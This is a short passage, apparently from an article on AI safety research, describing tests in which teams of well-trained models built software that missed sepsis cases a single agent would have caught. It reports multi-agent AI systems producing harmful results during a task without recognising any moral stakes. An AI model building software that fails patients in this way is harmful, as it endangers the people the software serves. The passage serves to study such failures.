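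The tests also put one model alone in a dilemma that was fairly easy to recognise. Srinivasan and colleagues used teams of models that Anthropic had already trained to behave well, and many of the teams still built software that missed sepsis cases that a single agent's software would have caught. Nothing in that task looked like a moral dilemma to a coder working on one part of the program.
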